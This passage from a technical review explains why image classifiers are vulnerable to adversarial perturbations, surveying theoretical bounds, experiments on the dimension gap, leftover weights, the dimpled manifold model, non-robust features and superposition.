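where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To keep the errors as far as possible from everything else, a model would have to pack them into a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. With n = 500 and a 1% error rate, the formula gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would mean cutting the error rate to about two in a million.

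The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors among 20 million test points. They then attacked it without leaving the data manifold. After each gradient step, the attack rescaled the point to its original length, which kept it on the same sphere and preserved its correct label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. But 0.18 is not so small compared with the gap of 0.3 between the two spheres.

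Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum, so these networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

One of the designs shows how a network can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

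Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1,

where the zᵢ are rotated coordinates of the input. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution. With a million training points, more than half of the 500 coefficients fell outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues again found no errors in 20 million test points. At a typical point, coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attack looks for the rare points where they do not.

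The theorem concerns only errors on the data manifold. It contradicts the idea that adversarial examples exist only off the manifold, but it does not show that off-manifold errors are inevitable. A classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 makes no errors on either sphere or at any point less than 0.15 from one, in any direction. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits robustness only for models that make errors on the data.

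Each sphere is also a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so the spheres have almost no dimension gap, unlike photographs. The n in the theorem reflects the dimension of the data, so adding pixels that never vary would not change the result. For a sphere with about 30 dimensions, roughly the upper end of the usual estimates for CIFAR-10, a 1% error rate would mean the average distance to the nearest error could be as large as about 0.4. In the team's experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors on fully trained networks, although some may have existed.

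Networks trained on real images seem to fall far short of the theorem's limit. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3. A classifier could therefore make about as many mistakes on clean digits as this network, but with the mistakes much further from typical images.

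### Classes spread over a cube

Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that applies even to classifiers with no errors on clean data. They scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so an image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. U is the maximum probability density of a class. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a fraction v of it has U = 1/v.

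Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. The probability that a random image from this class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a point with a different label is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the exponent of the original theorem. In the proof, the other labels cover at least half of the cube, so by concentration of measure, the points further than ε from every point with another label have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The probability that the class puts on these safe points is therefore at most U times that volume.

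Suppose that two classes each fill half of the unit cube of possible images, so U = 2. The perturbations usually allowed on CIFAR-10 form a much smaller cube around each image, with corners at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the image. At ε = 1.74, the bound implies that more than 99.99% of the images in such a class are misclassified or vulnerable. The bound does not depend on the dimension n, but the diagonal of the unit cube has length √n, so a perturbation of fixed length becomes smaller relative to the diagonal as images get larger.

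The bound is much weaker for L∞ attacks, the kind used in the usual CIFAR-10 test. With ε = 8/255 it falls below zero even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets really do grow that slowly in L∞, so the weakness is not a fault of the proof. For example, if the correct label depended only on whether one pixel value was above one half, just 6% of the cube would lie within 8/255 of the boundary.

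The larger problem is that if images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, they occupy zero volume, so U is infinite and the bound gives no information. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding slight noise to every pixel, which gives the data some volume, and then applying the bound to the noisy images. This does not help much when the noise is small. For a flat manifold parallel to the sides of the cube, noise of up to 8/255 per value leaves the data only 16/255 thick in each of the n − d directions off the manifold. U is then about 16^(n − d), which is far too large for the bound to give any information about small perturbations.

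Shafahi and colleagues also examined whether more pixels make robustness harder to achieve, by enlarging MNIST so that each pixel becomes a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that the L2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly the factor b. The L2 length of the images grows by the same factor, so the extra pixels do not change the best achievable robustness relative to image length. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weaknesses in training. For adversarially trained networks, the tolerable perturbation doubled each time the width and height doubled, in line with the theory.

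Shafahi and colleagues then compared two datasets with similar numbers of values per image: 56 by 56 MNIST, with 3,136, and CIFAR-10, with 3,072. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They think the images' complexity is largely responsible, since varied photographs fill more of the space than digits and so have a smaller U. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

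### From errors in noise to errors under attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) started with one image rather than with assumptions about how images are distributed. They added random Gaussian noise to the image and asked how close the nearest error should be, given how often the network misclassifies the noisy copies.

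For a linear classifier the answer is exact. Suppose that the image x lies at a distance d from a flat decision boundary. Noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value also has standard deviation σ in the direction of the boundary, and it causes an error when it pushes the image further than d that way. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 1% under that noise, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original input. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. An error rate of only 1% under large random changes therefore implies that a small, well-aimed change will also cause an error. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

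Neural networks don't have flat decision boundaries, so the team tested how well the formula predicts the distance to their errors. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, this distance was close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted.

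The predicted distances were less accurate for some individual images. Noise with σ = 0.08 caused the model to classify a photograph of a panda as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

Ford and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat decision boundary reaches this limit. The networks they measured were already close to it, so making them more robust around noisy images would require reducing their error rate in noise. At σ = 0.1, raising the median distance from 0.23 to 0.5 would require reducing the error rate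 from 1% to at most about 3 in 10 million.

This theorem applies to noisy copies of an image. Almost none of them fall near the clean image at the centre of the noise, so only the experiments connect errors in noise to attacks on clean images. One adversarially trained network on MNIST was an exception. Its decision boundaries were far from flat, so it could resist small perturbations without doing any better in noise.

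Unlike the errors on the concentric spheres, most of these errors are off the manifold, because random noise points almost entirely off it. But they are inevitable only if errors on noisy inputs are also inevitable. On the Squiggles curves, training with noise removed most of both kinds of error. It worked less well on photographs. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of up to σ = 0.15 had 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

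### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist at all. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and assume that the data stay away from its edge. Their first theorem says that if some classifier has a robust error of at most δ against L2 perturbations of length ε, then at least one class has a set S such that

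P(x in S) ≥ 1 − δ and volume(S) ≤ C · exp(−nε),

where x is drawn from that class and C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives its label. Nearly all of the class must therefore fit into an exponentially small part of the space. Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated". The word has a different meaning in "concentration of measure", so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call these classes "localised" instead.

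The proof relies on the fact that most of a high-dimensional object's volume is close to its surface. An image is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside the region with its label. For most of a class to be safe, then, most of it must lie in the part of that region left after removing a layer of thickness ε from the edge. If the region is inside the unit ball, that part has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. Removing a layer of 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 leaves about 97% of the volume in three dimensions, but only about 4 parts in 100 trillion in 3,072 dimensions.

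Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small set and be impossible to tell apart, so the second theorem also requires separation. Suppose that each class k has a set Sₖ containing all but a share δ of the class, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except those also within ε of another class's set.

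In the earlier example, the two classes on the horizontal axis meet both conditions. They have zero area in the plane and are 0.6 apart, so the classifier that predicts B when x₁ > 0 withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.3. Much smaller perturbations cause errors in the classifier based on x₁ + 2x₂ on the same data, so the geometry does not make those errors unavoidable.

Pal and colleagues also constructed an example on the sphere to show how the earlier impossibility results can fail to rule out robust classifiers. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, and its density rises to infinity at that point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because of the infinite density, Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the sphere places no limit on robustness. A flat boundary separates the classes, and its robust error is only about 5% for perturbations of length 0.01.

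If the classes are thin and far enough apart, the dimension gap leaves room for a classifier to be correct within a wide margin around each of them. According to the artefact view, the same gap leaves a network's behaviour off the manifold undetermined.

The theorems do not establish whether classes of photographs are far enough apart, or show how to find the robust classifier from limited examples. Pal and colleagues point to human vision as evidence that such a classifier exists. The estimate that humans correctly classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images gives their argument some support.

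### Real images at higher resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised real classes are and whether attacks get easier as the number of pixels rises. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes to vary the number of pixels without changing the content. Their three datasets were VegSeed (photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 kinds of dish) and ResynthDB (pictures from ten image generators, classified by generator).

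They express the size of an attack as the mean squared error (MSE), written γ, which is the average squared change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Since ε² = nγ, Shafahi and colleagues' bound becomes

1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

A 96 by 96 colour picture has n = 27,648 values. If γ = 10⁻⁴, then nγ is about 2.76, exp(−πnγ) is about 0.00017 and the denominator is about 10.4. With U = 1, the bound is about 0.99998, so almost every picture would be misclassified or open to attack.

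To estimate U, the team drew a box around all the pictures in a class, aligned with their principal directions of variation, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

A class that fits in this box has a density of at least exp(λn) somewhere. For VegSeed at 96 by 96, λ averaged 2.91 across the classes. The sides of such a box have a geometric mean of exp(−2.91) ≈ 0.054, or about 14 of the 255 brightness steps. Over 27,648 dimensions, this makes U at least exp(80,456). The bound is then a negative number with nearly 35,000 digits, so it doesn't constrain the probability. It would rise above zero only if γ exceeded about 0.93, which means turning nearly every black value white and every white value black.

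The estimate of λ is rough. Each VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, expanded to at least 30,000 by flips, rotations, crops and other edits, and new photographs could easily fall outside the box. But at γ = 10⁻⁴ the bound is uninformative unless λ is below about 0.0004, so even a very large error in the estimate would not make it informative. In all three datasets λ also rose with resolution, which moves the data further from meeting the theorem's requirements.

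Attacks nevertheless got easier by this per-pixel measure. The team trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and three datasets. The defences were adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. For each network, the team recorded the MSE at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the pictures the network had classified correctly. The table gives this MSE for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, along with the L2 distance √(nγ) it implies.

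| Dataset | MSE at 64 × 64 | MSE at 400 × 400 | L2 distance at 64 × 64 | L2 distance at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The MSE fell by a factor of roughly 6 to 23. The total L2 distance rose, but by less than the 6.25-fold increase in the pictures' width and height. A viewer would see a fainter change at the higher resolution, so MSE, which is averaged per pixel, is probably the fairer measure. Forcing a particular wrong answer took about two to four times the MSE of forcing any wrong answer.

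The team leaves open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks. An idea in the proof about enlarged MNIST digits helps narrow this down. A classifier for 256 by 256 pictures can average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the 64 by 64 result to a network trained at that size. Averaging never increases the MSE of a perturbation, so fooling the combined classifier takes at least as large an MSE as fooling the small network. The combined classifier also keeps the small network's accuracy.

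Higher resolution therefore cannot by itself lower the best robustness per pixel a classifier can achieve. The high-resolution networks were easier to fool because of the features they had learned to use, perhaps fine detail that raises accuracy but can be altered by very small perturbations. Giving up that detail may reduce accuracy, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks for smaller images were typically less accurate on clean images.

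## Why trained networks are sensitive in directions their data never use

Robust classifiers can exist in high dimensions, but ordinary training rarely produces one. One possible reason is that the training loss does not depend on a network's weights for directions in which the training data never vary.

### A weight that training never changes

In the earlier example in the plane, where all data lie on the horizontal axis, a linear classifier computes the score

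s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts B when s is positive. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss L:

∂L/∂w₁ = L′(s) · x₁ and ∂L/∂w₂ = L′(s) · x₂.

Every training point has x₂ = 0, so ∂L/∂w₂ is always zero. Training never changes w₂, which keeps its random starting value.

Suppose that training brings w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its random initial value of 5. The point (1, 0) then has a score of 1. Moving it to the decision boundary takes a step of 1 along x₁ but only 0.2 along x₂. The classifier is right on all natural data, and its weakness along x₂ comes entirely from the initial value of w₂.

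Weight decay removes this fault. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so if the fraction is 0.001, w₂ falls from 5 to about 0.034 after 5,000 steps. If w₁ is still 1, an input must now move about 30 along x₂ to reach the boundary. Weight decay also shrinks w₁, but the loss pushes only w₁ back up. Starting w₂ at zero would work too.

Leftover weights add up when there are many unused inputs. A hundred unused inputs with leftover weights of 0.5 each make the classifier as sensitive as a single unused input with a weight of 5 would, because √100 × 0.5 = 5.

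### The dimension gap and the cost of covering it

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that a key source of adversarial examples is the gap between the dimension of the data manifold and that of the surrounding space, because each extra dimension gives an attacker another direction in which to perturb the input. When they placed the same two concentric circles, one per class, in spaces of more and more dimensions, ordinary networks became steadily less robust.

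*How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) confined attacks to a subspace and found that success depended on the size of the perturbation and the subspace's share of the input dimensions. A simple calculation suggests why. The gradient's projection onto a random subspace with v of the D dimensions is typically √(v/D) times as long as the full gradient. An attacker limited to 50 of 500 dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. An attacker limited to the 3,042 off-manifold dimensions of CIFAR-10 would need almost no increase.

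Adversarial training tries to fix the network's answers in a ball around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that these balls can cover very little of the tube around the manifold, in which a robust classifier has to be right. For N training points on a d-dimensional manifold of volume V, the share of the tube that they cover is at most

N · (ε^d / V) · π^(d/2) · Γ((D − d)/2 + 1) / Γ(D/2 + 1),

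where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For fixed N, this share goes to zero as the dimension gap grows.

When the dimension gap is large, almost all of the tube's volume lies near its outer surface, where the balls are narrow. At height h above a flat manifold, a ball of radius 1 centered on the manifold reaches only √(1 − h²) sideways, which is 0.14 at h = 0.99.

The pair tested this on two parallel 20 by 20 squares, one per class, a distance of 2 apart. They placed 225 training points in a grid on each square, so that balls of radius 1 around the points just covered the squares. The formula then simplifies to about 3.5/D, so in 100 dimensions the balls cover at most 3.5% of the tube. After adversarial training with ε = 1, attacks with smaller perturbations still succeeded easily, and more easily as the dimension gap grew. Raising the total number of training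 points from 450 to 6,498 helped, but the network remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the original 450 points and gave each input the label of the closest one.

A nearest-neighbour classifier does well here because moving straight up from a square increases the distance to all of that square's training points without changing which of them is closest. It needs training points only at intervals along the manifold, and the ratio between the numbers of points the two methods need can grow exponentially with d. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy while an adversarially trained network fell to 0%. This comparison is less convincing because the attack targeted the network, and a custom attack on nearest neighbours did fool them.

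The covering theorem limits what training on balls can guarantee, but a network may still extrapolate correctly between them. For example, the rule x₁ > 0 is correct throughout the plane, however few training points there are. A large dimension gap therefore creates opportunities for error but does not explain why training produces errors.

### Leftover weights in a neural network

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that leftover weights can do the same damage in a simple neural network. Its output is

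N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x), with i running over m hidden neurons.

A neuron is active when wᵢ · x is positive. Its output weight uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m, and the sign determines which class its output counts toward. The data lie in a linear subspace. Training changes only the vectors wᵢ, and each update is a multiple of a training input, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the data never changes.

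With a standard random start, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to the data almost certainly has a length of at least

√( (k/m) · (D − d)/(2D) ),

where k is the number of active neurons. If half of the neurons are active, D = 3,072 and d = 30, this is about 0.5. If the slope stayed constant, a step of 2 would then bring a score of 1 down to zero. By comparison, an input whose 3,072 values are all about 1 has a length of 55.

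The slope may change along the way, so the team also constructed a perturbation that provably changes the classification. They added up the leftover parts of all the neurons that push the output towards one class and subtracted those of the neurons that push it towards the other. These random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so moving in the resulting direction raises the input of every neuron in the first group and lowers it for every neuron in the second. The direction does not depend on the image, so it can flip the classification of every data point, with its sign reversed for one of the two classes.

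The guarantee is weak for inputs of realistic size. The team's bound on the length of the step is

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(D/(D − d)),

where k′ counts the active neurons that vote against the current answer. If these are a quarter of all neurons, the bound is about 45 for a score of 1, not much less than the length of the input. The proof also requires a dimension gap of at least 32(m − 1) · ln(m²D), which at CIFAR-10's size allows only eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique.

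Their remedies match the linear example. Dividing the starting weights by a constant divides the perpendicular gradient by the same constant, and T steps of weight decay multiply that gradient by (1 − ηλ)^T, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. The team also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, off-subspace and unrestricted attacks had to change an image more to reach the decision boundary, while attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected.

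Photographs fit this account less well, because no flat subspace contains them exactly. The 216 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most account for 95% of the variance, and the other 5% is spread over the remaining 2,856. Training therefore still changes the weights in those directions, but slowly. Convolutional networks also apply the same small filters across the whole image, so their weights do not correspond to single directions in pixel space.

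### Sensitivity that training itself creates

Haldar and colleagues accept that initialisation matters in practice but deny that it is the main cause. They rely on a theorem that, if a network like this one is trained indefinitely, the direction of its weights approaches that of a weighted sum of the training examples. If all the examples lie in a subspace through the origin, so does that sum. The part of the initial weights outside the subspace does not shrink, but the part inside grows until the outside part is negligible by comparison.

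This can take a very long time. In the linear example, with data at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 and the standard logistic loss, w₁ grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps. At a step size of 1, w₁ takes about 5 × 10²¹ steps to reach 50, which is ten times the leftover w₂. So despite the limit, leftover weights could still cause errors in networks that people train in practice.

Haldar and colleagues' own model adds a second source of sensitivity. The data form k clusters, each with one class label. Each cluster is a d-dimensional patch shifted by a random offset in the full space. All images in a cluster share this offset, so it doesn't add to the local intrinsic dimension, but it helps identify the cluster and therefore the class. In the plane, this would be like putting class A at height −0.1 and class B at height 0.1. A network that uses height to tell the classes apart is vulnerable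 to an attack that changes the height by slightly more than 0.1.

For a fully trained two-layer network, the smallest off-manifold perturbation that changes the answer is at most of the order of

- d / (c · √(k(D − d)τ²)) in L2, and
- d · √(2 ln(2(D − d))) / (c · (D − d) · τ) in L∞,

where τ² is the variance of the offsets in each coordinate and c is the share of clusters that belong to the rarer class. The theory takes τ² to shrink like d/D, which keeps the total length of the offsets roughly constant. The L2 bound then levels off as D grows, whereas the L∞ bound shrinks to zero.

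As the number of coordinates grows, only the L∞ size of the off-manifold perturbation vanishes, because more coordinates share the same total change. A perturbation of L2 length 1 changes each value by 0.036 if it spreads evenly over 784 values, and by 0.0018 over 307,200. The corresponding bounds for on-manifold perturbations do not vanish. In L2, they are similar to or slightly smaller than the off-manifold bounds, so the theorem gives no reason to expect off-manifold attacks to be easier under that measure.

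In simulations with an intrinsic dimension of 100, raising the ambient dimension made networks easier to fool with L2 perturbations, up to a point, and unrestricted attacks moved further off the manifold. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly. This doesn't contradict Melamed and colleagues' results, because the offsets in these simulations carry information about the class, so minimizing the loss keeps restoring the weights that weight decay shrinks.

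The team next put grey borders of increasing width around MNIST digits. Wider borders made networks easier to fool in both L2 and L∞, even though the border was the same in every image and a network could have ignored it and stayed exactly as robust. The L2 effect levelled off, consistent with the theory. The L∞ result was the same on Fashion-MNIST.

Each grey border pixel has the value 0.5, so the derivative for its weight is nonzero, and training adjusts the weight to act as an extra constant in the score. If the border were black, with every pixel zero, these derivatives would be zero, as for w₂. A wider border gives an attacker more of these adjusted weights to exploit. The extra vulnerability therefore comes from training and not from any information in the data.

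The last experiment used ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension rose only from about 21 to 23 while the number of values per picture rose from 12,288 to 307,200. All the networks reached 99% accuracy, but those trained on larger pictures were more vulnerable to L∞ attacks, as in the resolution study of seeds, dishes and generated pictures. Resolution is a less clean test than a grey border because larger pictures also contain fine detail that a network can learn to use.

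### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that a network's decision boundary runs almost along the data manifold instead of cutting across it. In the paper's main illustration, two classes form a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet halfway up a cube. The trained network's boundary is a nearly horizontal surface that dips just below the squares of one class and rises just above those of the other, rather than the vertical walls between squares that one might expect.

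"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. In the clinging phase, if the decision boundary starts well above the data manifold, all the examples of one class are on the wrong side of it. Training pulls the boundary down toward those examples, and the other class does not pull it back. A boundary that starts below the manifold moves up for the same reason. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends around individual clusters to put them on the correct side.

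A simple formula shows why such a boundary would be fragile. Let z be the height above the sheet and h(x) the height of the boundary at position x, and suppose that the score near the sheet is

s(x, z) = G · (z − h(x)).

Natural images have z = 0, so their score is −G · h(x), and a score of size 1 requires a dimple of depth 1/G. A larger vertical slope G allows shallower dimples, which are easier to learn, but a vertical step of 1/G is enough to reach the boundary. With G = 5, that step is 0.2, as in the linear example.

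The model also explains why perturbations usually look like noise, since they point straight off the manifold rather than towards images of the other class. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to bend more sharply and may miss small clusters. This would explain why accuracy on clean images falls.

To test the model on photographs, Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, but the distance was already small before training, so clinging explains only part of why the boundary is close to the images.

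Later results limit the model further. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) found in two-dimensional experiments that when the classes are separable along the manifold, the boundary quickly takes a stable shape that depends only on the on-manifold direction, rather than staying close to the data. They also cite earlier findings that reducing images to their main directions of variation with principal component analysis does not make networks as robust as expected. This is a problem for any explanation that relies on unused directions alone, because the reduction removes those directions.

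Shamir and colleagues say the main open problem is explaining why attacks transfer between networks. It isn't clear why separately trained networks would have dimples that the same attack can exploit.

### Patterns too faint for people to see

The best-known alternative explanation is that this sensitivity comes from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but a network learns them because they lower its loss.

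Their main evidence is an experiment with wrong labels. In the two-class version that Shamir and colleagues describe, a network learns to distinguish cats from guacamole, and every training image is then perturbed until the network assigns it to the other class. A second network is trained from scratch on the perturbed images, each labeled with that wrong class. None of the training images that look like cats are labeled "cat", yet the second network classifies a good share of ordinary test images correctly.

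Leftover weights cannot explain why the second network succeeded on clean images. Suppose the first network is a linear classifier with w₁ = 1 and a leftover weight w₂ = 5. An attack moves (1, 0) to (1, −0.4) and (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.4), and the experimenter swaps their labels. A second linear classifier, fully trained on these points, learns a negative w₁ and gets every clean point wrong. The second network in the real experiment did succeed on clean images, so what it learned from the perturbations must also help to classify them.

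Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. The perturbed cats lie just below the manifold and are labeled "guacamole", while the perturbed guacamoles lie just above it and are labeled "cat". If the second network's boundary bends to pass between each perturbed image and its original, it puts the clean images on the correct side. But a flat boundary along the original manifold would separate the perturbed images just as well, with twice the margin, and would leave the clean images exactly on the boundary. The explanation therefore depends on the second network learning the more complicated boundary.

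Shamir and colleagues call the two accounts complementary and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. Strictly, though, the two accounts concern different directions. A feature that helps predict the class of clean images must vary among them, so the data use its direction at least slightly, whereas leftover weights concern directions the data don't use at all.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas et al. accept that overfitting to a finite sample and high dimensionality, as well as features, can cause adversarial vulnerability. They also accept that a network does not necessarily learn every non-robust feature in the data.

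Haldar, Xing and colleagues' follow-up bridges the two accounts by redefining off-manifold directions as those with low variance. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot but overlaps between the classes, since some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having a beak varies little but separates the classes perfectly. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance direction, which makes learning in the low-variance direction slow by a factor of about

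(σ_on/σ_off)²,

where σ_on and σ_off are the standard deviations in the two directions. If one is 100 times the other, the low-variance weights need about 10,000 times as many steps. Until then the boundary leans too heavily on wing length and passes too close to some of the data.

This makes the opposite prediction to the linear example, in which the off-manifold weight was too large. If the follow-up is right, training networks in the ordinary way for long enough should make them more robust. The team trained small convolutional networks on clean images for up to 1,000 epochs, with a second-order optimiser that takes larger steps where the loss is flatter. Accuracy under attack kept rising long after the training loss had reached about zero. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, it reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it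 reached about 60% after 4,000 epochs with an ordinary optimiser. Networks with batch normalisation, a common method of rescaling signals between layers, did not improve.

The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to believe, because it beats the 47% that the paper quotes for an adversarially trained network. All of these tests used projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the loss. Very long training increases the correct class's lead in score, s, and the gradient shrinks roughly like e^(−s). Once the computer rounds the gradient to zero, the attack has no direction to follow, even if a misclassified input is nearby. The results need confirmation from attacks that do not depend on the size of this gradient.

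### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also activates others slightly. This interference does little harm on natural inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly and make the interference add up.

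Gorton and Lewis's toy network stores 100 features in 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. If it represents all the features equally, with directions as evenly spread as possible, the most efficient perturbation for raising one feature (ignoring thresholds) raises it √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 times as much as a perturbation of the same size to that feature alone. About 80% of the perturbation's squared length then goes into the other 99 features, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. It also changes what "off-manifold" means, because each of these features appears in natural data but this combination rarely does.

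Gorton and Lewis changed the amount of superposition in their toy networks by varying how often features were active, and vulnerability mostly rose with superposition. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's internal signals from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the signals of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition but does not measure it directly.

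On this account, the experiment with wrong labels works because perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on clean images. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two theories more closely by proposing that adversarial training makes a network lose non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less superposition. On a synthetic dataset with known robust and non-robust features, the network lost exactly the non-robust ones. If real networks behave the same way, the drop in superposition that Gorton and Lewis measured could be partly a side effect of losing those features rather than the cause of robustness.

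### How much can better training fix?

The leftover weights in the linear example and the grey borders around digits are faults of training alone. A classifier can ignore those inputs without losing accuracy, and weight decay or smaller starting weights remove at least the leftover weights. But weight decay is already standard in training image classifiers, and they still fail under attack, so leftover weights are probably a small part of the problem for photographs. Because leftover weights are random, they also don't easily explain why some attacks carry over between networks, though their randomness is consistent with Liu and colleagues' explanation of why many don't.

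Non-robust features are a harder problem because using them improves a network's accuracy on the data. More training on the same images with the same loss would not change that. Adversarial training changes the loss, and training with noise changes the data. Either can make faint patterns useless, as noise seems to have done on the Squiggles curves, but the network then loses whatever accuracy those patterns provided. It is possible to classify the photographs well without depending on these features, though, since people do so without noticing them.

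Nobody has measured how the failures of a large image network divide between these causes. The failure of dimension reduction and the success of training on wrong labels both suggest that most are learned. This weakens the artefact view, which attributes off-manifold errors to a lack of data. A network that relies on a faint pattern has seen it in plenty of training data, and the attack works by reversing that pattern, which correctly indicated the label in the training images.

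## Do attacks on real images leave the manifold?

Researchers could check directly whether pixel attacks on letters and curves drawn by a program leave the data manifold, and these attacks mostly do. Researchers have to estimate the manifold for photographs, and the result depends heavily on the estimate and on what they compare.

### The thickness problem

Kindermans and Staats built their synthetic curves partly because it is hard to decide whether a natural image is on the manifold. Lenses distort scenes in different ways, and compression adds artefacts. Nobody fully understands the process that generates photographs, so nobody can rule out that a camera could produce a particular perturbed image.

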